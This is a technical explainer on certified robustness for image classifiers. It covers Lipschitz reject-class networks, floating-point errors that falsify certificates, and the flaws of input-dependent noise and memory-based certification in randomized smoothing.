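The band doesn't stop an attacker from pushing an input into the reject class, and a network that rejects everything would satisfy the definition. Leino and colleagues therefore train the network to avoid unnecessary rejections. The correct label of a training image is never ⊥, so training penalizes every rejection. The penalty also discourages large values of *K*. On CIFAR-10, their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.8, compared with more than ten million for a network trained in the ordinary way. A search for the steepest change in the trained network found 11.0, so the true constant is between 11.0 and 15.8.

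They compared the method with randomized smoothing and with two earlier deterministic methods, KW and BCP. The CIFAR-10 results below are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class | 77.0% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 5.8 seconds |
| KW | 60.1% | 50.9% | 2,516 seconds |
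| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | 36,846 seconds |

Smoothing certified more images but took about ten hours. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the reject-class network had slightly higher certified accuracy than smoothing (62.8% against 59.1%). An ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design reached 85.7% accuracy, nearly nine percentage points higher than the network with the guarantee.

The separation between classes holds only if the constants *Kᵢ* are true upper bounds. Leino and colleagues estimate each layer's norm with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer to a vector until the stretching factor settles. Stopping too early can underestimate the norm, which makes the certified radius too large. They accept a rough estimate during training but run the method to convergence before issuing certificates.

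### Rounding in the radius

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* shows that rounding in computer arithmetic can make certificates in both families false. Its attack finds the direction that leads most quickly to the decision boundary and moves the input that way by the computed radius. It then tries many slightly different roundings of the result, looking for one within the computed radius that changes the prediction.

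For random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack succeeded about half the time in high dimensions when the length of the change to the input was computed with ordinary rounded arithmetic. This test is lenient because rounding can make the computed length too small. In a stricter test, where a guaranteed upper bound on the length had to be within the radius, the success rate was about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% in the lenient test and 0.16% in the strict one.

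The tests on neural networks used only the lenient measure. For each image, the attack found an altered version that the network classified differently. A verifier then checked whether the network was robust up to the distance between the two images, which a sound verifier must not certify. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a network with a single hidden neuron. A verifier based on the Gurobi solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for a network with 100 hidden neurons. Against randomized smoothing on MNIST, the attack succeeded up to 21.11% of the time, although the failure probability was only 0.1%.

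Many of these errors are tiny. For one MNIST image, the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. An error that small would create a conflict only if two regions were already almost touching. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not always work, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In the paper, extreme inputs and weights produced errors as large as 1,000.

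The paper's solution is rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The program computes a range for the radius and returns its lower end. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

### Rounding in the noise

Voráček and Hein found a larger problem in randomized smoothing, where rounding can make a certificate wrong by a wide margin. Their base classifier takes one number *x* and checks whether (*x* − *a*) + *a* equals *x*, where *a* = 210/255. The two are always equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ. The check can therefore show whether *x* might have come from adding noise to *a*, because that addition leaves a recognisable pattern in the last digits.

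At σ = 0.5, essentially all noisy copies of *a* pass the test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. The smoothed classifier therefore assigns different classes to *a* and 0, which are about 0.82 apart. Yet standard certification gives a radius of 1.9 around *a*. It also gives a radius of roughly 0.04 around 0, based on the 54% majority there. The region certified around *a* therefore contains the centre of a region certified for the other class at the same noise level.

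The proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images come from overlapping distributions, so that the vote at one image carries information about the vote at the other. It fails with rounded numbers because the two sets of copies may hardly overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein can find another image that differs by at most 2/255 in each number, where a noisy copy of the first has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible copy of the second.

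The same trick also worked on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two. The classifier had 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, but each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a test set it knew in advance, and use an ordinary network for all other images.

Their solution avoids using rounded arithmetic to add noise. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the method rounds noisy values to whole numbers too. It can then calculate the probability of each possible noisy value to high precision and draw values directly from random integers. In the example above, the certified radius falls to 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82.

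If the program draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image, certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. With new noise for each image, it takes 31.70 seconds. Reusing the noise leaves each certificate's failure probability unchanged, but the failures are no longer independent, so false certificates may occur together.

For the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, the correction barely changed certified accuracy. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, it was 60.0% with the sound method and 60.2% with the standard one. So far, large errors of this kind have occurred only with base classifiers built to produce them.

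Voráček and Hein consider rounding errors less serious for networks with small Lipschitz constants. Each layer adds an error of about 10⁻⁸ in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and later layers cannot magnify it much. A program can track the error while it computes the scores and reduce the radius accordingly.

### Verifying the network as deployed

Even a perfectly calculated radius may not hold for a deployed network, because the network runs in rounded arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* demonstrates this with small "detector" neurons inside an MNIST network. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The detector can then switch on a hidden part that changes the network's predictions. One version of the network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

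Other detectors respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. One network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten. A company could therefore certify a network and then change its behaviour by altering the batch size.

The paper tested ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN, DeepPoly and MIPVerify, on the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten certified images for a network that behaved differently at another precision and for a network with a detector that only a few orders of addition would trigger. None of the eight environments tested triggered this detector, but a verifier that is supposed to cover every possible execution should still have allowed for it.

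These networks were built to deceive, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks are affected. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that numerical differences in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs from current verifiers. Fast algorithms for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, perform the additions in different orders and can produce different outputs from the same weights.

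To be sound for the deployed network, a verifier would need to know the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every addition. If these are fixed, interval propagation is sound as long as it follows the same order. If the order can vary from run to run, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find this order, and conjectures that finding it is NP-hard.

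ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough of these details. A few research groups therefore write the network's full implementation, usually in C, and verify that program instead. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a known limit on its rounding error.

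## Why does choosing the noise separately for each input break the guarantee?

Choosing a noise level to suit each image often increases its certified radius. But the certificate for an image applies to a smoothed classifier that uses that image's noise level on every input. An altered version of the image gets its own noise level, so a different smoothed classifier classifies it, and the certificate doesn't cover that classifier. Rounding errors also make the deployed classifier differ from the certified one, but unintentionally.

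### Why one noise level doesn't suit every image

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the base classifier returns B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A everywhere else. A noisy copy of the point 0 stays in the B interval with probability 2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1. At σ = 0.25 that is about 95%, so the smoothed classifier returns B. Once σ exceeds about 0.74, the probability drops below one half and the smoothed classifier returns A. It then returns A at every other point too, because B is most probable at 0. Inputs this close to a boundary therefore need small noise to keep the label the base classifier gives them.

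The point 2 is 1.5 away from the nearest boundary. At σ = 0.25, the classifier labels practically all its noisy copies A, but the finite number of samples keeps the certified radius below about 0.95. At σ = 0.5, the same number of samples would typically give a certified radius of about 1.46, so the larger noise suits this point better.

In the conference version of *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) describe the same tension in image classifiers. When they ran Cohen and colleagues' method, accuracy was 81% at σ = 0.12 and 47% at σ = 1. Most of the loss came from abstentions, which rose from 4% to 29%. Heavy noise also affects some classes more than others. They cite an experiment by Mohapatra and colleagues in which accuracy on CIFAR-10 cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, where accuracy on ships was still 68%.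 The explanation offered is that cats tend to lie in enclosed regions, which shrink under noise just as the B interval does.

The best noise level also varies widely between images. Sun and colleagues found this by computing the level that gives the largest certified radius for each CIFAR-10 test image. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, found that the best level for a network trained at σ = 0.5 averaged 0.36 for deer and 0.84 for cars.

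### Searching for the largest radius

For each image, Alfarra and colleagues search for the noise level σ that gives the largest radius *R*(σ), without changing the trained network. They replace the two vote shares in the usual radius formula with the network's average confidence scores for its top two classes, because these scores change smoothly with σ, while vote counts change in jumps and have no useful slope.

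The search starts from the noise level used in training. In each round, the program draws standard noise (with standard deviation 1), multiplies it by the current σ and adds it to the image. It then runs the network, computes *R*(σ) and finds the slope of *R* with respect to σ. Multiplying standard noise by σ makes σ an ordinary number in the calculation, so the program can obtain the slope by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in neural networks. Finally, it moves σ uphill:

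new σ = old σ + 0.0001 × slope.

After a set number of rounds, the program takes the final σ and runs the standard certification procedure on 100,000 new noisy copies. Most of the experiments used only one noisy copy per search round, so the search takes little compute. With 900 rounds, the average time to certify a CIFAR-10 image rose from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds.

Alfarra and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained by Cohen and colleagues' method. They reported that choosing the noise separately for each image raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. When they also chose the noise per image during training, the figures rose to 50.4% and 58.4%.

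The search doesn't always have a peak to find. Súkeník and colleagues point out that *R*(σ) usually grows without limit, because very heavy noise sends most copies into whichever class fills most of the space. For the point 2 on the line, the exact values are:

| Noise level at the point 2 | Share of noisy copies classified as A | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 93.9% | 1.55 |
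| 2 | 87.9% | 2.34 |
| 4 | 91.2% | 5.42 |
| 10 | 96.1% | 17.6 |

As σ grows, A's share falls at first because more copies land in the B interval, then recovers as the noise scatters them far beyond it. The radius rises throughout, so the search stops at a point that depends on the number of rounds. Alfarra and colleagues chose this number by comparing results. Súkeník and colleagues regard it as a limit on σ that is justified in practice but not in theory.

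They also object that the code limits both scores to between 0.02 and 0.98 during the search. The final certification can support a probability above 0.9999, so the limit makes small noise levels look worse than they are. While both scores are at their limits, each round raises σ by about 0.0002, so 900 such rounds would raise it by about 0.18.

### Which classifier does the certificate describe?

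Let *g*ₛ be the smoothed classifier that uses the noise level *s* at every input, and let σ(*x*) be the level that the search selects for *x*. The system in use, *h*, selects the noise first and then classifies:

*h*(*x*) = *g*σ(*x*)(*x*).

The certificate at *x* comes from the formula for a single noise level, so it guarantees only that *g*σ(*x*) gives the same answer at *x* and at every *x*′ within the radius. But when *x*′ is the input, the system selects σ(*x*′) and returns *g*σ(*x*′)(*x*′). The certificate covers that answer only if *g*σ(*x*′) and *g*σ(*x*) agree at *x*′, and the search does not ensure that they do.

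Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper that, because the system chooses a new noise level for every input, it may give an input inside an existing certified region a different class from the one certified there. Their remedy is to store earlier regions and adjust new answers to fit them.

Sun and colleagues prove that no such adjustment is necessary if the noise level is constant within some distance of *x*. The certificate then holds up to that distance or the usual radius, whichever is smaller. For example, if an image has a computed radius of 2.34 but the noise level changes at a distance of 1, the proven radius is only 1.

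### A conflict on the line

The earlier base classifier returns B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A elsewhere. Suppose the system uses σ = 2 at the point 2 and σ = 0.1 at the point 0.

At the point 2, a noisy copy lands in the B interval with probability

Φ((0.5 − 2)/2) − Φ((−0.5 − 2)/2) = Φ(−0.75) − Φ(−1.25) ≈ 0.227 − 0.106 = 0.121.

A therefore has probability 0.879, and the radius is 2 × Φ⁻¹(0.879), or about 2.34. The certified region runs from −0.34 to 4.34.

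At the point 0, a noisy copy leaves the B interval only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about 6 times in 10 million. The system returns B with a radius of 0.1 × 4.86, or about 0.49, so this region runs from −0.49 to 0.49.

The point 0 lies inside the region certified as A, but the system classifies it as B, so the certificate at 2 is false for the system in use. Sampling error doesn't cause this, because the calculation uses exact probabilities. With 100,000 samples, the radius at 2 would typically be about 2.31, so the region would still contain 0.

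The system would be consistent if it used either noise level everywhere. With σ = 2 at both points, A gets about 80% of the votes at 0, so the system predicts A there, as the certificate at 2 guarantees. With σ = 0.1 at both points, the radius at 2 is only 1.5, and the two radii add up to 1.99, just less than the distance between the points.

The conflict appears only when noise levels are mixed. The proof for a single noise level relies on a class's score, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), changing by at most the distance moved, so A's score can fall by at most 2 between the points 2 and 0. With σ = 2 at both points, it falls from 2.34 to 1.70. With σ = 2 at the first point and σ = 0.1 at the second, it falls from 2.34 to −0.49, a drop of 2.83. These last two scores come from different functions, so the limit on how quickly each function can change does not bound the difference between the scores.

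Choosing σ to maximise the radius does not prevent this. At the point 2, the rule would choose a σ even larger than 2, as the table shows. At the point 0, B leads when the search starts from σ = 0.25, and the exact radius for B grows towards 0.5 as σ shrinks. (Alfarra and colleagues' code limits the scores, which would make the best σ about 0.21, where the prediction is still B.) When the search starts above σ = 0.74, A leads and the search raises σ, so even the prediction at 0 depends on the starting σ.

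The two regions still overlap if the noise for the input at 2 is reduced from σ = 2 to σ = 1. Its radius is then 1.55, and the other region's radius is 0.49. These add up to 2.04, which is more than the distance between the inputs, although neither region contains the other's centre.

The example exaggerates what the published search would do. With a step size of 0.0001, a search would need tens of thousands of rounds to raise σ from 0.25 to 2 at the point 2. The example disproves the claim that a radius computed this way is always valid, but it doesn't show how often the shorter searches in the experiments produced a false certificate.

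Súkeník and colleagues give a similar counterexample in the plane. Their base classifier assigns one class inside a disc of radius 1 and another outside it. For a point 50 units from the disc's centre, a long enough search returns a certified radius well above 50, so the certified region contains the centre. But a search that starts at the centre with σ = 0.25 reduces the noise and returns the disc's class.

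### Are the published certificates invalid?

Súkeník and colleagues found four earlier papers that vary the noise between inputs, and they call the results of three mathematically invalid. The three are the original 2020 version of Alfarra and colleagues' paper, a follow-up called ANCER that also varies the noise between pixels, and *Insta-RS*, which uses a different search. The 2023 survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* also notes that these methods have weak theoretical foundations.

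Calling a certificate "invalid" could mean that the proof doesn't establish it or that it is false. The counterexamples show that the proof doesn't establish it, because a sound method has to work for every base classifier and this one fails for very simple ones. The certificate for a particular photograph may still be true, because a trained network may give the same answer throughout a region even if the noise level varies within it.

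Súkeník and colleagues also prove that in high dimensions, such as those of real images, even a small difference in noise level between two inputs can make it impossible to certify one from the vote shares at the other. They argue that a search using one random copy per round is very unlikely to keep the noise level steady enough to avoid this. The gap in the proof therefore probably matters beyond toy examples. But the result concerns the worst base classifier with the observed vote shares, and the actual network may behave better. Their claim that a radius is surely not valid if the noise level differs much inside it is correct about what the vote shares can prove, but it doesn't imply that an adversarial example exists.

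The missing proof is already a serious fault for anyone relying on the certificate, and it also changes what the reported scores mean. Without a repair, the 47.8% on CIFAR-10 is the share of images that have a large enough radius under their own smoothed classifiers, not the certified accuracy of any single system.

### Fixing the noise at the clean input

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, accept this diagnosis but claim to avoid the problem without storing anything. Their method, UCAN, gives every pixel value its own noise level and can also add a fixed offset to it. In the version with the best results, a small neural network looks at the image *x* and produces a list of noise levels σ(*x*) and a list of offsets μ(*x*). A noisy copy of the image is then

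*x* + μ(*x*) + σ(*x*) · ε,

where the program multiplies each number in the noise ε by its own level. Since the levels differ between pixels, the certified region is a stretched ball, wider in the directions that get more noise. The radius of the largest ordinary ball inside it is the standard radius multiplied by the smallest level.

Their argument for soundness is that σ(*x*) and μ(*x*) depend only on the clean image. When the theorem considers an altered image *x* + δ, it keeps the settings from *x*:

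*g*(*x* + δ) = the most frequent class of *f*(*x* + δ + μ(*x*) + σ(*x*) · ε).

With the settings fixed, this is ordinary randomized smoothing after a change of scale, so the standard theorem applies. The printed proof makes a small error by also rescaling the image itself, which can be fixed by rescaling only differences from *x*. The theorem is therefore correct for the classifier it defines.

But that classifier needs two images, the altered one to classify and the clean one to supply the settings. Suppose an attacker changes the point 2 on the line into the point 0. The theorem guarantees the answer A if the system still uses σ = 2. If the system receives only the point 0, it will generate the settings for 0, use σ = 0.1 and return B.

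The system can't correct this, because the point 0 could also arrive as an unaltered input, in which case the theorem requires σ = 0.1 and the answer B. The system would therefore have to answer A when the input 0 began as 2 and B when it began as 0, which no function of the received input alone can do. The two certificates are consistent only because they describe different classifiers.

Hong and colleagues' own prediction program takes a single image, generates noise settings from it and classifies noisy copies of it. If an attacker has altered the image, the program generates its settings from the altered version, and the theorem doesn't cover the result. Hong and colleagues write that the robust region holds conceptually, "rather than actually injecting noise into the perturbed inputs". But a deployed smoothed classifier has to add noise to whatever it receives, including perturbed inputs.

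The certificate also fails in the other direction, when a user certifies an input after it arrives. Suppose an attacker has moved the input from 0, which the system would have classified as B, to 2. The system classifies 2 as A, with a certified radius of 2.34. The original input lies within that radius, so the user would wrongly conclude that an attack of this size could not have changed the answer.

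### When is the clean input available?

In a benchmark, the clean image is always available because the experimenter takes it from the test set and certifies it before anyone alters it. Hong and colleagues' theorem fits this setting. The scores show how far each test image could be altered without changing the prediction if the noise settings stayed the same as those chosen for the clean image.

A deployed system would need to get the noise settings from somewhere other than the image it receives. For example, a camera pointed at one road sign could store the settings for a reference photograph of that sign and apply them to every later frame. The smoothed classifier would then be fixed, so the certificate for the reference photograph would hold. But the settings would no longer adapt to each new image, which was the purpose of the method.

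The theorem would also apply if a trusted sender computed the settings from the clean image and sent them through a channel that an attacker can't tamper with, while the image travelled through an exposed one. But a sender with a clean image and a secure channel could classify the image and send the answer, so the receiver wouldn't need a robust classifier.

These limits affect how UCAN's reported results compare with those of earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 65% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their table. Many of the methods in that table use one noise level for all images, so their certificates describe a single classifier that needs only the received image to make a prediction, whereas UCAN's 65% is based on a separate classifier for each test image.

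UCAN also has a version that learns one list of noise levels and offsets for a whole dataset. These settings don't depend on the input, so the theorem covers the deployed classifier directly. Hong and colleagues describe this version's improvement in certified accuracy at a given radius as modest. The large gains come from the version that reads the clean image.

The offsets suggest one way such gains could arise without any robustness in practice. Suppose the settings network recognises a cat in the clean image and adds a strong pattern that means "cat", and the base classifier learns to classify by the pattern and ignore the rest of the image. Almost every noisy copy is then classified as "cat". In the theorem, an attacker can't change the pattern because it is computed from the clean image, so the certified radius can be as large as the sampling allows. But a real attacker would only have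 to change the image enough to fool the settings network, which has no certificate.

UCAN's offsets are large enough to carry the class. In the version that reads each image, each offset can range from −1 to 1. Over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the offsets could have a combined ℓ2 length of up to about 55, which a classifier could easily detect through noise of level 1. Hong and colleagues do observe large offsets, which they interpret as compensation for the high noise levels. This doesn't show that the offsets carry the class, but the theorem would hold even if they did. To find out whether the deployed program is robust, someone would have to attack it with the settings recomputed for every altered image.

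### Other searches for the best noise level

The same question arises for any method that computes a noise level from the input and then applies the formula for a single level. A better search finds the largest radius more reliably, but neighbouring inputs can still get different noise levels.

*Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) starts several searches from different noise levels. As Súkeník and colleagues describe it, each search changes the level in steps until the radius stops growing, and the method keeps the best result. It averages 500 noisy copies at each step, so it is less erratic than a search with one copy. But the starting levels and step sizes are partly random, and two neighbouring images can easily end up with different levels. Chen withdrew the preprint in September 2021.

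Kung and Chen's method, QCRS, uses a binary search to find the noise level that gives each image the largest certified radius. The search relies on the radius rising to a single peak and then falling as the noise increases. More than 90% of the images they tested showed this pattern within the range they examined. In each round, the program compares the radius slightly above and slightly below the middle of the range, then keeps the half on the side with the larger radius. Starting from a range of 0.12 to 0.5, six rounds find the best level to within 0.006. The search adds about 7% to the certification time, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the average certified radius from 0.429 to 0.509 for a network trained at σ = 0.25.

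The restricted range prevents the unlimited growth in noise that occurs at the point 2 on the line, but it still allows one image to use four times as much noise as its neighbour. Kung and Chen acknowledge that deployment may require a consistent noise level and call this a limitation of input-specific methods. They suggest adding Alfarra and colleagues' memory of earlier regions.

They also argue that the certification remains sound because a user can apply one consistent noise level in deployment. This is true if the user computes every certificate at that level, but the method then becomes ordinary randomized smoothing and loses the larger radii that came from choosing a level for each image.

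## Can a memory of earlier predictions prevent conflicts?

A memory of earlier predictions can prevent conflicts if a single system records every region it certifies and overrules any later prediction that disagrees with the record. Alfarra and colleagues added this method, called memory-based certification, to the published version of their paper. The system still chooses a noise level for each input, but it also stores the input, its predicted class and its certified region, and adjusts each new result to agree with what it has stored. Because the guarantee then comes from the record rather than the noise, it protects against fewer attacks than an ordinary certificate does.

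### Adjusting a new result

The system classifies a new input and computes a certified radius *r* in the usual way. It then compares the new region only with stored regions of other classes, because overlaps between regions of the same class are harmless. Let *rᵢ* be the radius of a stored region of another class, and *dᵢ* the distance from its centre to the new input.

If the new input lies outside the stored region but the two regions overlap, the input keeps its class and the system shrinks its radius to *dᵢ* − *rᵢ*. The system keeps only the largest ball around the input that avoids the stored region, because removing just the overlap would leave a shape that a single radius can't describe.

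If the new input lies inside the stored region, the system replaces its predicted class with the stored class. It also limits the new region's radius to the smaller of its original radius *r* and *rᵢ* − *dᵢ*, so that the new region fits inside the stored one.

The code that Alfarra and colleagues print with the paper leaves out the comparison with *r*. Suppose an input with *r* = 0.5 lies 0.2 from the centre of a stored region with radius 1.0. The written procedure gives the input a radius of 0.5, but the code gives it 0.8. Both radii are safe, because the system returns the stored class throughout the stored region. The smaller value has no particular justification, since the system computed *r* for a class that it then discarded.

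### The same two inputs in both orders

Suppose that without a memory, the system would classify input 1 as "cat" with a certified radius of 1.0, and input 2, at a distance of 0.7 from input 1, as "dog" with a radius of 0.5. Input 2 lies inside the cat region, so the cat certificate would be false.

If input 1 arrives first, the system stores the cat region unchanged. Input 2 falls inside that region, so the system labels it "cat", with a radius of 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3.

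If input 2 arrives first, the system stores a dog region of radius 0.5. Input 1 is outside that region, but its own region overlaps it, so the system keeps the label "cat" for input 1 and reduces its radius to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The two regions now touch, which causes no conflict if certified regions exclude their boundaries.

If "cat" and "dog" are the correct labels, the order also changes the scores:

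| | No memory | Input 1 first | Input 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | cat, radius 1.0 (false) | cat, radius 1.0 | cat, radius 0.2 |
| Input 2 | dog, radius 0.5 | cat, radius 0.3 | dog, radius 0.5 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Certified accuracy at 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

### Why the certificates hold while the memory lasts

Stored regions of different classes never overlap. An empty memory has no overlaps, and adding a region never creates one. If an input keeps its own class, its region is made small enough to avoid every stored region of another class. If it takes a stored class instead, its region lies inside an existing region of that class, which already does not overlap any region of another class.

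Suppose a later input *z* falls inside a stored cat region. It can't also be inside a dog region. The system returns "cat", as the certificate guaranteed, overriding the noisy votes if they favour another class. It must also return "cat" when the votes at *z* are too close to support any class, where ordinary smoothing would abstain.

This argument doesn't use noise levels, vote shares or the failure probability. If an unlucky sample produces a radius that is too large for the smoothed classifier, the system still enforces that radius, so the certificate holds. The classifier in this proof is the whole system, including its memory, and every new input can change how the system classifies the next one.

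### Attacks before the system stores the region

A stored region affects only inputs that arrive after it. If a clean image arrives first, the system gives the same answer to every later altered copy within the radius. But if an attacker alters the image before it arrives, the user can't infer from the certificate what answer the original would have received.

In the earlier example on the line, an attacker changed the input from 0, which the system would have labeled B, to 2, which it labeled A with a radius of 2.34. A memory of earlier predictions doesn't prevent this if it is empty when the 2 arrives.

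Once the system stores the region, it also returns A at 0, so the certificate is true of the system from then on. But the attack worked before the region was stored. A single noise level avoids this problem because processing an input does not change the classifier.

### Attacks on the order of inputs

Súkeník and colleagues object that the classifier depends on the order in which inputs arrive, which gives attackers something new to manipulate. In the example above, an attacker who expects input 1 could submit input 2 first and cut the radius of input 1 from 1.0 to 0.2.

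An attacker could also change an image's label without altering the image. Suppose a user is about to submit a photograph of a cat, and the attacker finds an image at a distance of 0.4 from it that the system classifies as "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker submits that image first, the photograph falls inside the dog region, and the system labels it "dog" with a certified radius of 0.1.

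Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the order of inputs can matter, but argue that it does so only when regions of differently predicted inputs overlap, which never happened in their experiments. This is correct for the images they tested, because the memory changes nothing when no pair conflicts. But those images were ordinary test photographs, which tend to be far apart, whereas an attacker would choose inputs close to the target. Their argument therefore supports the published scores but doesn't address the attack.

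Súkeník and colleagues say a fair comparison between methods should use the worst certified accuracy over all possible orders of the test images. Trying every order is infeasible with 10,000 images. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method to other shapes of region, instead reports a cautious figure, calculated by having the system abstain whenever two certified regions intersect. The paper reports few intersections and describes the effect of the order on its results as almost negligible.

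### Resets and separate copies

Erasing the memory invalidates every certificate issued so far. Suppose the system has certified input 1 as "cat" with a radius of 1.0 and then restarts with an empty memory. If input 2 arrives next, the system classifies it as "dog", although the old certificate guaranteed "cat" for it. An ordinary smoothing certificate would still hold after the restart because the network's weights haven't changed.

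Súkeník and colleagues criticise a similar method with an example that also applies here, a camera that recognises faces at the entrance to a high-security building. The camera would have to keep the same classifier for its whole working life, because a restart would let attackers target predictions from the previous session. Saving the memory to disk would solve the problem of routine restarts, but deleting the file or replacing the network would still cancel the certificates.

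Separate copies of the system cause the same problem. Suppose two phones run the same network, and the first phone receives input 1 first while the second receives input 2 first. The first phone guarantees "cat" at input 2, but the second phone has already classified it as "dog". Each phone is consistent with its own record, but its certificates hold only on that phone. Súkeník and colleagues contrast this with ordinary smoothing, where a certificate for a fixed model holds on any device at any time.

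A shared memory would fix this only if the copies took turns using it. If two copies process inputs 1 and 2 at once, both may read the memory while it is empty and then store conflicting regions. The system therefore has to compare each result with the memory and store it in a single uninterrupted step. The slow part, choosing the noise and counting the votes, doesn't depend on the memory, so the copies could still do it in parallel.

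### Storage and running time

The memory grows with every input. At one byte per number, a million CIFAR-10 images take about 3 gigabytes and a million ImageNet images about 197 gigabytes. A car camera recording 30 frames per second would produce a million images in just over nine hours. Súkeník and colleagues say this storage could be a serious burden in autonomous driving.

Alfarra and colleagues estimate the expected work for a new input as

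*Np* + (1 − *p*)(2*N* + *n*),

where *N* is the number of stored inputs, *p* is the probability that the new input lies inside a stored region, and *n* is the cost of computing a new certificate. The system first compares the input with all *N* stored regions. If one of them contains the input, the system can return the stored class without running the network. Otherwise it computes a certificate and makes up to *N* more comparisons to see whether the new region needs to shrink.

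In the experiments, processing took an average of 1.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, up from 1.6 for ordinary smoothing, and 136 seconds per ImageNet image, up from 109.5. These times include both the memory and the search for the noise level, so they don't show how much time the memory alone adds. The test sets also held at most 10,000 images, and the number of comparisons with stored regions would keep rising in a system that ran for years.

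Prediction also takes much more computation. Eiras and colleagues point out that memory-based certification uses one procedure for both prediction and certification. An ordinary smoothed classifier can predict without computing a certificate, using as few as 100 noisy copies of the input, which take about a tenth of a second at the speed measured on ImageNet. A memory-based system must also compute the certified region, because later answers depend on it, so it draws about 100,000 copies for each new input.

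Eiras and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the storage and computation the memory requires. Operators regularly update deployed models and should clear the memory each time, which also keeps it small. A k-d tree, a search structure that sorts points by their coordinates, could avoid comparing each input with every stored one. But k-d trees usually lose most of their advantage when points have thousands of coordinates, as images do. Eiras and colleagues recommend the memory-based method for offline work, where speed is not critical.

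### Does the radius formula still matter?

Súkeník and colleagues think the biggest problem is probably that the system's guarantees would hold whatever radius it assigned. For a classifier with a single noise level, σΦ⁻¹(*p*) measures how far an input can move before the prediction might change. Once the memory enforces the predictions, they argue, σΦ⁻¹(*p*) is "just a random formula".

They describe a naive method that would beat every published one. It classifies each image with an ordinary network, or with very little noise, and gives all images the same radius. The radius only has to be small enough that regions in the test set don't overlap. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would be small enough.

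If that estimate is right, the memory would never have to intervene, and certified accuracy at a radius of 4 would equal the network's ordinary accuracy, which is above 90% for a good CIFAR-10 network. Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of at most 4.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of only 2. The naive method would score far higher than that without making the network any more robust.

Alfarra and colleagues accept that the memory could work with arbitrary radii, but argue that large regions would capture many later inputs of other classes and mislabel them, while small regions would offer little robustness. In their view, radii from smoothing strike a better balance.

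That is plausible for a system that receives many similar images. But a benchmark without conflicts can't show it, because a large radius doesn't reduce accuracy until another input falls in or near the region. Testing the claim would require comparing the smoothing radii with a constant radius on inputs close enough together for badly chosen radii to cause errors.

### Ellipsoids instead of balls

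Like UCAN, ANCER gives each number in the image its own noise level σᵢ, so the certified region is a stretched ball, or ellipsoid. It contains every altered image *x* + δ for which

√(Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ *r*, where *r* = ½(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

The ellipsoid extends a distance *r*σᵢ from its centre along axis *i*. For an input with two pixel values, if the noise levels are 1 and 0.25 and *r* = 1, it extends 1 along one axis and 0.25 along the other. The largest ball inside it has a radius of only 0.25 and leaves out much of the region. Eiras and colleagues therefore also report a "proxy radius", *r* times the geometric mean of the noise levels, which grows with the region's volume and is 0.5 in this example.

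For each image, ANCER first runs Alfarra and colleagues' search for a single noise level. It then adjusts the separate levels to maximize the proxy radius, while trying to keep the ball from the first search inside the ellipsoid. On CIFAR-10 networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy at an ordinary ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 51% with fixed noise, 62% with one level per image and 77% with ANCER. On ImageNet, the figures were 56%, 59% and 70%. ANCER took 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 147 seconds per ImageNet image.

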